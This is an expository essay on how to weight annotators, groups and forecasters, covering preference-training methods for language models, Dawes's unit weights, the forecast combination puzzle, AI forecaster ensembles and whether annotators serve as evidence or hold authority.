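Developers can also learn individual opinions without learning the weights. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes "jury learning", in which a system models every annotator and practitioners decide how much each demographic group counts. This keeps the weights under human control, but the predicted opinions may still be less accurate for dissenters. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that models of individual annotators are more accurate for people who agree more with others. Accuracy had no statistically significant positive association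 with the number of labels a person supplied, so asking dissenters for more labels may not close the gap.

### Reliability weights in preference training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid–Skene to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. It estimates each annotator's error rates for three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are tied. It then drops pairs whose most likely true label is a tie.

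The weight of each remaining comparison depends on how much the reliable annotators agree. If five equally reliable annotators split 3 to 2, the comparison has a weight of about 0.51 under the paper's main formula, compared with 0.88 if they all agree. Contested comparisons therefore change the model less during training. An annotator's reliability affects both the choice of the "true" answer and the weight of the comparison.

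The method assumes that "a latent true preference exists" for every comparison. Huang and colleagues add that this preference is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. The calculation still treats any label that differs from it as an error, so it can't distinguish an annotator who misread the question from one with different values.

The method was tested on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the method raised the win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. Most other results improved, some by much more. But the benchmarks report only overall win rates, which can't show whether the resulting models serve annotators with low reliability scores worse.

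The share of MultiPref comparisons classed as ties rose from 12 to 29 percent. Huang and colleagues regard the additional ties as ambiguous data that would confuse the model. Some may instead reflect differences in annotators' values, and removing those would leave the model with less guidance on the questions where the choice of weights matters most.

Estimation error also affected the scores. The lowest scores on MultiPref belonged mainly to annotators who had labelled very few comparisons. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, did not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of annotations as if it were a person. They found systematic differences between the positions and better results on most measures, but treating positions as people makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from knowing which people are reliable.

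### Group scores and AI judges

Srewa and colleagues' APPA rule gives more weight to groups that the model serves badly, whether or not other groups agree with them. These weights are wrong if the measured scores misrepresent how well the model serves a group, which could happen if the reward model producing the scores was trained on little data from that group.

A developer could also ask a language model to judge whose interests matter most in each case. The developer could reword the question to check whether the weights it assigns are stable, and the people affected could say whether it had overlooked something. Stable weights could still be unfair, because the model might make the same mistake every time.

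### Population share

Methods that weight groups usually need data on who belongs to each group. Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons can't reliably reveal the ranking by average reward. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such comparisons can still be used to set limits on how many people could hold each view.

They define a group as everyone with the same first choice. Members of a group prefer their favourite in every comparison, so the group can't be larger than its favourite's lowest level of support:

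w_i ≤ u_i = the smallest value of P(answer i preferred to answer j), over all other answers j

Their rule gives answer i with probability u_i / Σ u_j. If an answer loses badly to even one other answer, few people can rank it first, so the rule rarely gives it.

The comparisons often don't reveal exactly what share of people holds each ranking. Kim and colleagues describe one population in which a third of people rank three answers 1-2-3, a third 2-1-3 and a third 3-1-2. In another, two thirds rank them 1-2-3 and a third 3-2-1. In both populations, two thirds of people prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two thirds prefer 2 to 3.

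| Answer | First-choice share, one population | First-choice share, other population | Upper bound u | Probability under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Whichever population is real, each group's favourite appears at least three quarters as often as the group's share would justify. Kim and colleagues prove that their rule satisfies four axioms:

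- *Monotonicity.* If someone moves an answer up their ranking, its probability doesn't fall.
- *Pareto efficiency.* If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer is at least as probable.
- *Population-proportional alignment.* Each favourite's probability is at least α times its group's share. The value of α is positive but depends on the population.
- *Population-bounded manipulability.* If one group misreports its preferences, its favourite's probability is at most γ₁ times the group's share plus γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two numbers add up to 1.

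For this rule, γ₁ and γ₂ are both one half. A group with 20 percent of the population can therefore never raise its favourite's probability above 60 percent by misreporting. The possible gain is often much smaller than this limit allows.

In another of their examples, 30 percent of people rank three answers 1-2-3, 45 percent 2-1-3 and 25 percent 3-1-2. Answer 1 wins under the Borda count, which standard training follows. If the 45 percent falsely rank answer 3 above answer 1, their favourite, answer 2, wins outright. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, the same lie raises answer 2's probability from 36 to 45 percent, which is the group's true share of the population. People can still gain by misreporting their preferences, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

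Proportionality makes the chosen answers less popular on average. Kim and colleagues compared methods using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the film chosen by standard RLHF to a randomly selected one 78 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the proportional rule. But standard RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance of being chosen, while the proportional rule gave every favourite at least 49 percent of its proportional share. No method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations, where M is the number of answers, or a tenth with 20 answers.

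These learned weights are meant to recover equal weight per person when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. A developer can check the estimates by asking a representative sample for their first choices and counting the replies. The estimates will be wrong if some groups supply more comparisons than others, because the method measures support among comparisons rather than among people. Even a correct count wouldn't show that first choices are what should matter. The rule ignores how strongly people feel, and its proportionality guarantee doesn't cover their second choices.

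### Past decisions

Weights can also come from earlier decisions on behalf of a group. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, give the example of public health officials who opened and closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. A social welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one number, and the aim is to find the function that best explains what the officials chose. Pardeshi and colleagues consider functions of this form:

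W = (Σ w_i u_i^p)^(1/p)

Here u_i is person i's utility, which must be positive, and w_i is their weight. The parameter p determines how much priority the function gives to people who are badly off. The function is a weighted sum at p = 1 and a weighted product at p = 0, and it approaches the minimum utility as p falls towards minus infinity. The learner must estimate both the weights and p.

Each decision rules out some combinations of weights and p. In the public-service example, policy X gives groups A, B and C scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and policy Y gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. An official who chose Y might have added up the scores with equal weights. Or they might have given the groups weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and set p at −1, which gives Y a score of 0.61 and X a score of 0.45. We can't tell from one choice whether the official treats the groups equally or favours A but worries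 about anyone doing very badly. To tell which explanation is right, we need more decisions, with different patterns of gains and losses.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that when the weights are known, the number of past choices needed to learn p grows with log d, where d is the number of people. When the weights are also unknown, it can grow with d log d, which for 18 people is 18 times as large, ignoring constants. Fixing the weights in advance can therefore greatly reduce the data needed, even if the developer still has to learn how much the decision-maker favours those who are badly off.

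Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method using the estimated utilities of 18 people involved in a food-donation service, including donors, volunteers and staff. They simulated the decisions by choosing a value of p and a random set of weights and generating noisy choices from them, then checked whether the method could recover p and the weights. The estimated weights came closer to the true ones with more data and less noise. This shows that the method can work when a decision-maker follows a function of this form, but real officials may not follow one. The method also takes everyone's utilities as given, though the researchers acknowledge that utility estimates are never completely accurate.

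A developer could leave some real decisions out of the fitting and check whether the learned function predicts them. If it predicts them wrongly, the weights, the utilities or the form of the function must be wrong. But successful predictions only show that the function describes how the officials behaved. If they had always ignored group C, the method would learn a weight near zero for C and could predict their next decision well.

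## Why equal weights often predict as well as fitted ones

Predicting an official's next decision is one case of the older task of combining several pieces of information to forecast an outcome that someone can later check. That outcome is called the criterion. A statistician with a record of past outcomes can fit the weights by choosing those that bring the combined score closest to the outcomes. Fitted weights can't do worse than equal weights on that record, but equal weights often predict new cases just as well.

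### Unit weights in psychology

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared people's judgement with two simple formulas. Both put the predictors on a common scale and add them up. One uses unit weights, so every predictor counts the same and people choose only its sign. The other uses regression, the standard way of fitting weights to past outcomes.

| Outcome | People | Predictors | Judges | Unit weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
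|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, Illinois | 90 students | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 111 students | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Each figure in the last four columns is a correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect linear relationship. The judges were clinical psychologists in the first study, other graduate students in the second and an admissions committee in the third. In both student studies, unit weights predicted new cases slightly better than fitted weights did, and much better than the judges did. For the psychiatric patients, fitted weights predicted better than unit weights, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34.

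The last two columns show the effect of estimation error. Regression weights achieved a correlation of 0.69 on the Illinois students they were fitted to but only 0.57 on new cases, because some of the patterns in the original sample were coincidences. With 861 patients, coincidences had so little effect that the correlation didn't drop.

These studies are small, and the Oregon committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students. Unit weights beat regression by 0.03 in Illinois and 0.10 in Oregon, but gaps of that size could be luck. The studies are stronger evidence that unit weights predict about as well as fitted weights in small samples than that they predict better.

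Dawes cites several simulation studies for the rule of thumb that regression needs about 15 to 20 observations per predictor before it beats unit weights on new cases. The psychiatric study had 78 per predictor and the Illinois study had 9, and the rule fits both results. The Oregon study had 37, but the researchers fitted the weights on half the students, leaving about 18 per predictor. The exact threshold depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the predictors are related to one another.

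Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, also tried 10,000 sets of weights for each study that were random except for having the correct signs. The average random set beat the judges every time, scoring 0.30 on the psychiatric diagnoses, 0.51 on the Illinois grades and 0.39 on the Oregon ratings. Unit weights must do better than the average random set, because they are the average of many random sets, and averaging keeps what the sets have in common while cancelling some of their differences.

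Experts are still needed to choose the predictors and to know whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long patients lived, but a regression that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

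Unit weights also work with negative signs. Dawes predicted marital happiness by subtracting how often couples argued from how often they made love. Of 30 couples who called themselves happy, only two argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Dawes recommends simple weighting for public decisions too, including Denver's choice of police ammunition.

### The flat maximum

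Random weights can predict this well because many different sets of weights produce almost the same ranking. Accuracy therefore falls only slightly over a wide range of weights around the best ones, an effect called the flat maximum.

Take two standardised predictors, X and Y. One person ranks applicants by 2X + Y and another by X + 2Y, so they disagree completely about which predictor matters more. If X and Y have a correlation of r, the correlation between the two people's scores is

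(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

When the predictors are uncorrelated, r is 0 and the formula gives 0.80, the figure Dawes reports. When r is 0.5, it gives 0.93. So someone who reverses the importance of the two predictors still ranks people in much the same order.

In regression, a weighted sum's accuracy (its correlation with the outcome) equals its correlation with the best weighted sum multiplied by the best sum's accuracy. Suppose the best weights are 2 and 1, and their accuracy is 0.60. The table shows the accuracy of two other sets of weights.

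| Correlation between predictors | Best weights (2, 1) | Equal weights (1, 1) | Reversed weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| −0.8 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Equal weights lose very little of the correlation in the first two rows but nearly a third of it in the last, where reversed weights become useless. Dawes accordingly says that the result seems to hold generally as long as the predictors are not negatively correlated. When two predictors are negatively correlated, they mostly cancel in the sum, leaving a small difference whose size depends heavily on the exact weights.

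Signs matter for the same reason. A predictor with the wrong sign works against the others, and no amount of averaging repairs that.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists met the same problem when they began combining forecasts. Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. In 1906, for example, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the truth (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger asked whether unequal weights could do better than equal ones, and worked out the best ones.

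Suppose two forecasters are right on average. Their errors have variances of σ₁² and σ₂² and a covariance of σ₁₂, which measures how far their errors move together. The weight on the first forecaster that makes the combined error as small as possible is

w₁ = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

and the second forecaster gets the rest. The formula rewards forecasters for being accurate and for making different mistakes from everyone else.

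Suppose the two forecasters' errors have variances of 1 and 1.5 and a covariance of 0.8. The best weights are then 0.78 and 0.22. But nobody knows the true covariance, and someone who estimates it from a short record might get 1.1. The formula would then give the first forecaster a weight of 1.33 and the second a weight of −0.33.

| Method | Weight on first | Weight on second | Variance of combined error |
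|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Weights from accuracy alone | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Best-weight formula, wrong covariance | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.23 |

The last combination is worse than both a plain average and the first forecaster alone. The formula's denominator gets close to zero when forecasters make similar errors, so a small mistake in the covariance has a large effect on the weights. Bates and Granger saw this risk, and also proposed weighting each forecaster by past accuracy and ignoring the covariance, as in the second row. Wang and colleagues report that later comparisons on many more series favoured this simpler method.

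*Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) tested combined forecasts on economic data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. The individual forecasts were unstable and on average did worse than a simple benchmark, but combinations of them often beat it. The most successful combinations, such as the plain average, reacted least to recent performance. Stock and Watson called this pattern the forecast combination puzzle, which they defined as the "repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods" (quoted in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, 2026).

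The success of equal weights is a puzzle because the fitting procedure could have chosen them. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes it to error in estimating the weights from limited data. The argument is easiest to see when two forecasts are combined and the best weights are equal. Fixing both weights at one half is then exactly right, while estimated weights will be slightly off. The extra squared error from estimating is approximately the average squared gap between the equal-weight and fitted-weight forecasts, so it can't be negative.

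*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) points out that the usual proof that optimal weights give the best combined forecast treats them as fixed numbers, but estimated weights vary from sample to sample. This variation can bias the combined forecast even if every individual forecast is unbiased, and it makes the combined forecast's variance larger than it would be with fixed weights.

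### What fitting costs

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights offer little to gain in the first place. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, work out how little. Suppose there are m forecasters and T past outcomes. Each forecaster gets the predictable part of the outcome right on average but adds some noise. The expected squared error of a combined forecast then has two parts:

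L(w) = U + V(w)

U is the variance of what nobody could have predicted, and V(w) is the variance of the forecasters' combined noise under weights w. L_avg is the error of a plain average, and L_best is the error of the best weights.

The best weights have to come from data. Since they add up to 1, there are m − 1 of them to estimate, and in the most favourable case each one raises the expected error by 1/T of its value. The fitted combination therefore has an expected error of about

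L_best × (1 + (m − 1)/T)

Fitting pays when this is smaller than L_avg, which rearranges to

(L_avg − L_best) / L_best > (m − 1)/T

The left side is the relative loss from averaging, and the right side is the relative loss from estimating the weights. With 5 forecasters and 40 past outcomes, the right side is 4/40, so fitting is worthwhile only if the plain average is more than 10 percent worse than the best weights. U is part of both L_avg and L_best, so when an outcome is mostly luck, U makes up most of both and the choice of weights hardly matters.

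At the 15 to 20 observations per predictor in Dawes's rule of thumb, the loss from estimating the weights is roughly 5 to 7 percent. Given this condition, the rule amounts to a guess that equal weights are typically about that much worse than the best ones.

Elliott and Liao compared fitted weights with a plain average on real forecasts of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly predictions since 1968. They tested every set of three forecasters who had predicted more than 40 of the same quarters, 6,648 sets in all. The fitted weights were necessarily more accurate on the data used to fit them, but out of sample the plain average was more accurate in about half the sets. The two methods were about even, so fitting the weights generally gave no advantage. This is weaker evidence than 6,648 separate tests would be, because the same forecasters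 appear in many sets.

The survey data also suggest why averaging does well. Every pair of forecasters made positively correlated errors, and most pairs were about equally accurate. Elliott and Liao generated random error patterns with these features, in which the best weights were never negative. In the vast majority of these patterns, averaging was less than 5 percent worse than using the best weights. With seven forecasters and 100 past outcomes, nearly all the possible gains over averaging were smaller than the error added by estimating the weights. With 200 outcomes, 90 percent of the gains were still smaller than that error.

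Adding forecasters makes fitting weights less attractive. In these simulations, the average gain from unequal weights was about 1.5 percent with four forecasters and 1.6 percent with eight, while the loss from estimating the weights from 100 outcomes rose from 3 to 7 percent.

### Dropping forecasters and averaging the rest

Elliott and Liao also looked for the case in which a plain average does worst, assuming equally accurate forecasters, no negatively correlated errors and no negative weights. In that case, the best weights are equal for some forecasters and zero for the others. The forecasters with zero weight are near-copies of each other, and a plain average gives them too much influence over the result and gives too little to those who contribute something different. Similarly, three raters who copied from one website can outvote a better-informed rater.

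The table gives their simulated squared errors for groups of five forecasters. The fitted weights and the choice of subset are both based on 100 past outcomes, so the gain from the best weights must exceed 4 percent for fitting to help. The last column shows whether each gain does.

| Pattern of errors | Best weights | Plain average | Fitted weights | Average of chosen subset | Gain from best weights | Outcomes needed for fitting to pay |
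|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated forecasters and one who adds nothing | 1.250 | 1.280 | 1.301 | 1.295 | 2.4% | 167 |
| Two unrelated forecasters and three near-copies | 1.500 | 1.656 | 1.563 | 1.522 | 10.4% | 39 |
| Random, no negative weights needed | 1.463 | 1.487 | 1.525 | 1.513 | 1.6% | 244 |
| Random, negative weights allowed | 1.404 | 1.532 | 1.463 | 1.519 | 9.1% | 44 |

The condition correctly predicts whether averaging or fitting does better in all four rows. Choosing a subset works best in the second row, where the ideal weights are equal or zero. The procedure tries every group of at least three forecasters and keeps the one whose average had the smallest past error, which may be all five. It doesn't estimate weights within the group, so it has fewer ways to go wrong than regression.

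In the last row, where the best weights can be negative, fitted weights clearly predict better than equal ones. A negative weight is useful when one forecaster's errors closely track another's, because subtracting some of the first forecast removes the shared error. Taking a plain average or leaving people out can't do that.

Practical work has led other researchers to similar advice. Wang and colleagues describe methods that use past outcomes to choose which models to keep, then weight those models equally. Some average only the top performers. Another first removes any model less accurate than a simple benchmark, then breaks up pairs whose errors are highly correlated.

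### The case against the puzzle

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) attributes the puzzle largely to how researchers build and test combinations. It first argues that the usual statistical tests have low power, so they often miss real differences. In one simulation, the best weights on two models were 0.25 and 0.75. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the usual test detected their advantage over equal weights less than half the time. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that equal weights were just as good.

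Frazier and colleagues prove that the smallest gap between weights that the test can reliably detect shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. The flat maximum helps explain why. Near the best weights, the loss in accuracy grows roughly with the square of the error in the weights, so halving the error quarters the loss, which soon becomes too small to distinguish from noise in the outcomes.

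This part of the argument is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "no significant difference", but it doesn't show that fitted weights are better in any particular study. A difference that takes thousands of observations to detect also may not matter much to someone who only wants a good forecast. Smith and Wallis themselves concluded that the gain has no practical significance.

The second complaint is that forecasters normally work in two steps, fitting each model separately and then fitting weights to the finished forecasts. Frazier and colleagues recommend fitting the models and weights together in one step, so that each model's settings suit its place in the combination. They prove that with enough data the one-step combination beats both the equal-weight and the fitted two-step versions, except in special cases where the methods coincide.

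They tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, combining two standard models of market volatility. They fitted the combinations on 3,783 trading days from 1990 to 2004 and tested them on 3,772 days from 2005 to 2019. The log score they used is higher when a forecast gave more probability to what happened.

| Combination | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, two steps | 3.3481 |
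| Fitted weights, two steps | 3.3459 |
| Models and weights fitted together | 3.3596 |

The one-step version performed best, and the tests left little doubt about that. On a typical day, it gave the actual returns about 1.2 percent more probability than equal weights did.

But the one-step method changes the forecasts as well as the weights, so its success doesn't show that better weights would have improved a fixed set of forecasts. In the S&P example, they didn't. The method also requires access to the models' parameters, so it can't be used with economists in a survey or a commercial model whose developer supplies only its answers.

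Estimation error is also a poor explanation for why fitted weights did not beat equal weights in the S&P result. By Elliott and Liao's formula, which strictly applies to squared errors, fitting one free weight to 3,783 outcomes should increase the error by less than 0.03 percent. It is more likely that even the best weights would have predicted barely better than equal ones, or that the best weights changed after 2004.

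### Where fitted weights have won

Fitted weights have most clearly beaten equal ones in settings with a lot of relevant data. In the M4 forecasting competition, entrants predicted 100,000 series of business, economic and other figures. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos report in *The M4 Competition* that the second most accurate method was a weighted average of several forecasting models, with the weights chosen by machine learning. According to Wang and colleagues, the method set the weights for each series using 42 of its statistical features.

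A single series might have only a few dozen past values, which is too few to estimate many weights. Wang and colleagues note that the top three methods all avoided this problem by learning from all the series at once. This made T in the condition above very large. Simple methods were still not far behind. An equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall.

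Stable performance matters as well as the quantity of data, because past accuracy is useful only if it continues. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers with the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested combinations that gave more weight to teams with better records. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) reports that these combinations did well at forecasting deaths, where the teams' performance was good and steady, but less well at forecasting cases, where a team's skill changed from week to week.

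Equal-share investing is a parallel case. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared portfolios that put the same amount into each asset with portfolios based on estimated weights, and found the equal shares hard to beat. This is because the estimated weights depend on covariances that investors can measure only roughly. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) describes the same trade-off in forecasts of stock-market returns.

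#### Combining AI forecasts

Recent studies of AI forecasters mostly favour fitted weights, with some qualifications. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for the probability that statements about current events would turn out true. He fitted a logistic regression, a version of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to 160 older questions, then tested it on 94 questions that were settled only after all the models' training data ended. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better.

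The regression scored 0.241 and the plain average scored 0.313, which is 30 percent worse. By comparison, Elliott and Liao's formula implies that fitting 15 weights to 160 outcomes makes predictions roughly 9 percent worse. Fitting was also at a disadvantage here, because some models may have seen the answers to the older questions during training and so received too much weight.

However, answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25. The plain average did worse than that, and the regression did only slightly better. This suggests that the models were overconfident. A logistic regression can pull overconfident forecasts back towards 50 percent, so some of its advantage may have come from that correction rather than from giving better models more weight. Comparing the regression with a plain average corrected in the same way would separate the two effects.

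In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They used 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions about future events and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. They sorted the forecasters into 16 comparison groups, some of them overlapping, each with more than 1,000 shared subquestions, and learned the weights on separate data. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weighted pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, and in all 16 the best pair came within 5 percent of the strongest model's score.

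Peng and colleagues conclude that learning the weights mattered and that adding more models did not consistently help. Both findings fit the fact that a pair has very few weights to estimate and a larger pool has more. They also found that correcting each model's over- or underconfidence could not generally explain the gains. However, each group had about 70 pairs on average, and it is easier to find one good pair among 70 than to show that fitted weights improve a typical pair.

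Weighting helps much less when all the forecasts come from the same source. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur et al., 2025) tested this with an AI system that forecasts the same question several times. Taking the median of ten forecasts, or dropping the highest and lowest, did about as well as the plain average. Repeated runs of one system are interchangeable, so there is no reason to expect one run to deserve more weight than another. The system did improve when a supervising AI agent examined the disagreements between runs and tried to resolve them, but it did this by adding new reasoning rather than by reweighting the forecasts.

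### When each method wins

Under Elliott and Liao's condition, the number of past outcomes needed before fitting is worthwhile equals m − 1 divided by the relative loss from averaging.

| Forecasters | Averaging is 2% worse than the best weights | 5% worse | 10% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 outcomes | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| 15 | 700 | 280 | 140 |

These figures are minimums because they assume the forecasters' strengths and weaknesses stay the same. If those change, old outcomes become a poor guide, and collecting more of them may not help.

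Equal weights tend to predict better when the forecasters are similarly accurate and make similar mistakes, when outcomes are scarce or hard to predict, and when someone knowledgeable has already removed the useless forecasters and given every predictor the right sign. With a long and stable record to learn from, fitted weights tend to do better if one forecaster is much more accurate than the rest or if some errors can be used to cancel others. If the main problem is that several forecasters are near-copies of each other, dropping most of the copies and averaging the remaining forecasters can beat both methods.

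A forecaster doesn't know the relative loss from averaging at the start, but can estimate it by setting aside some outcomes and comparing both methods on them. Frazier and colleagues' results mean that with only a few dozen outcomes, a tie doesn't prove the two methods are equally good. A large difference would usually show up, though, and when it doesn't, equal weights at least have the advantage of not needing to be estimated.

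## Whether findings about prediction apply to preferences

Developers often have little data on each person or group, so it is tempting to carry the forecasters' case for equal weights over to AI training. As a list of premises, the argument is:

1. Some set of weights is the best one.
2. Anyone who estimates those weights from limited data will get them partly wrong.
3. Equal weights are usually close enough to the best ones to cost little.
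4. Equal weights are therefore at least as good a choice as estimated ones.

The results of Dawes and of Elliott and Liao support this argument in forecasting, under the conditions they describe. A forecaster can check whether those conditions held once the outcomes are known.

### The missing criterion

Suppose one economist predicts inflation of 2 percent and another predicts 4 percent. If inflation turns out to be 3.8 percent, that is a reason to give the second economist more weight next time. Now suppose a developer adopts policy Y from the public-service example. A year later, group A is 0.2 worse off than it would have been under policy X, and group C is 0.6 better off, exactly as their scores implied. These outcomes confirm the predictions, but they don't show whether A's weight should have been 0.33 or 0.7.

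Psychologists who study judgement have also needed an objective measure to test whether people's weights are accurate. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes two studies from 1954. In one, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from Rorschach inkblot tests. The patients had also taken an IQ test, so the researchers could compare the weight each clinician gave to each clue with the weight that best predicted the IQ scores. Some clinicians relied on useless clues. In the other study, clinicians judged how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. The researchers had no objective measure of the response, so they could only examine how closely a doctor and a psychologist agreed. In *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, John and Edwards (1978) wanted to test the accuracy of the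 importance weights that people report, so they first had to create a criterion by teaching their subjects an artificial formula for the worth of diamonds.

Dawes also recommends simple weights when a criterion exists but can't be measured yet. For example, a psychology department might want to admit the applicants who will have the most fulfilling careers, which nobody could assess until at least 20 years after they graduate. The department can't wait that long, but it can still standardise test scores, grades and letters of recommendation and add them up, because it has good reason to think each correlates with later success.

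Waiting would not settle how much weight group A should get relative to group C. Some philosophers would say a morally correct set of weights still exists. Even if they are right, developers have no observations to fit the weights to, so they can't find out how close equal weights come to the correct ones.

### Annotators as evidence and annotators with a say

Whether a criterion exists depends partly on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, which means that developers have reason to act on the annotators' choices because of who the annotators are, even if no independent standard makes those choices correct.

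The table uses Coyne's examples and adds what a developer could check the annotators' weights against.

| Role | Example | What could show a weight to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? | The designers' own answers |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | The correct dose |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs? | A representative survey |
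| Authority | Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | No observation |

Weighting each annotator's answer by the log-odds of their accuracy suits the question about medication. The forecasters' argument for equal weights also fully applies, because a plain majority vote may do just as well if the developer has few verified answers per annotator.

The election example is different. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne argues that choosing whether to answer or decline raises a question of democratic legitimacy. An annotator who wants the assistant to decline has no error rate on the question of legitimacy, so the log-odds formula can't give that annotator a weight.

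The same distinction affects how developers should treat disagreement. An annotator who often disagrees with the others may be careless if they are all reporting a fact, but a good sample of a divided population will be divided too. Coyne says it makes little sense to treat people as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing with one another or with the designers.

Coyne thinks that a lone crowdworker has no authority, but that a group can acquire some if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to be bound by its choices. Developers seldom give that consent explicitly. The researchers behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff in choosing annotators. The researchers' opinions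 were the criterion in that project, so weighting annotators by their agreement with those opinions would have been consistent.

One comparison can also mix several roles. An annotator may prefer an answer because it is both accurate and polite. Coyne recommends collecting judgements on each quality separately and handling each according to its role. The developer must then decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to politeness. Coyne accepts that this raises the same question again, since the decision could come from designers, evidence or an authorised group.

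Treating people as entitled to a say rules out weighting them by accuracy, but does not show that their weights must be equal. Coyne allows that a developer who accepts the authority model might give extra weight to members of a minority group. An argument for equal weights would need a claim about people's standing, such as that nobody affected has a greater right to decide than anyone else.

### Whether welfare could be the criterion

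A natural reply is that AI systems do have observable consequences. They leave some people better off and others worse off, and a developer could choose whichever weights produce the best results. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, take a step in this direction by defining how much each person gains from a deployed model. For a choice between two options, person n's gain compared with choosing at random is

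U_n = (n's utility from the first option − n's utility from the second) × (probability that the model picks the first − ½)

Suppose Rosa's utility is 2 points higher with the first option, Sam's is 1 point higher with the second, and the model picks the first 80 percent of the time. Compared with a model that picks each option half the time, Rosa gains 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 points and Sam loses 1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.3. These gains and losses are averaged over all the choices the model will face.

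To judge the model overall, someone still has to combine the two numbers. With equal weights the total is 0.15, so the model is better than a coin toss. If Rosa has a weight of 0.3 and Sam 0.7, the total is −0.03, and the coin toss is better. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a weighted sum and cite Harsanyi for its form, but they take the weights w_n as given. Using a single measure instead, such as average satisfaction, would not avoid the choice of weights, because an average gives everyone a weight of 1/N.

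Their results on constraints show that the same welfare measurements can raise or lower someone's weight, depending on which constraint the developer chose beforehand. If the developer requires that nobody's welfare fall below some floor, the best model maximises welfare with weights of w_n + η_n. The extra weight η_n is zero for people whose floor makes no difference and positive for those who would otherwise fall below it. If the developer instead limits how much one person's participation reduces everyone else's welfare, the best model gives less weight to people whose preferences reduce others' welfare.

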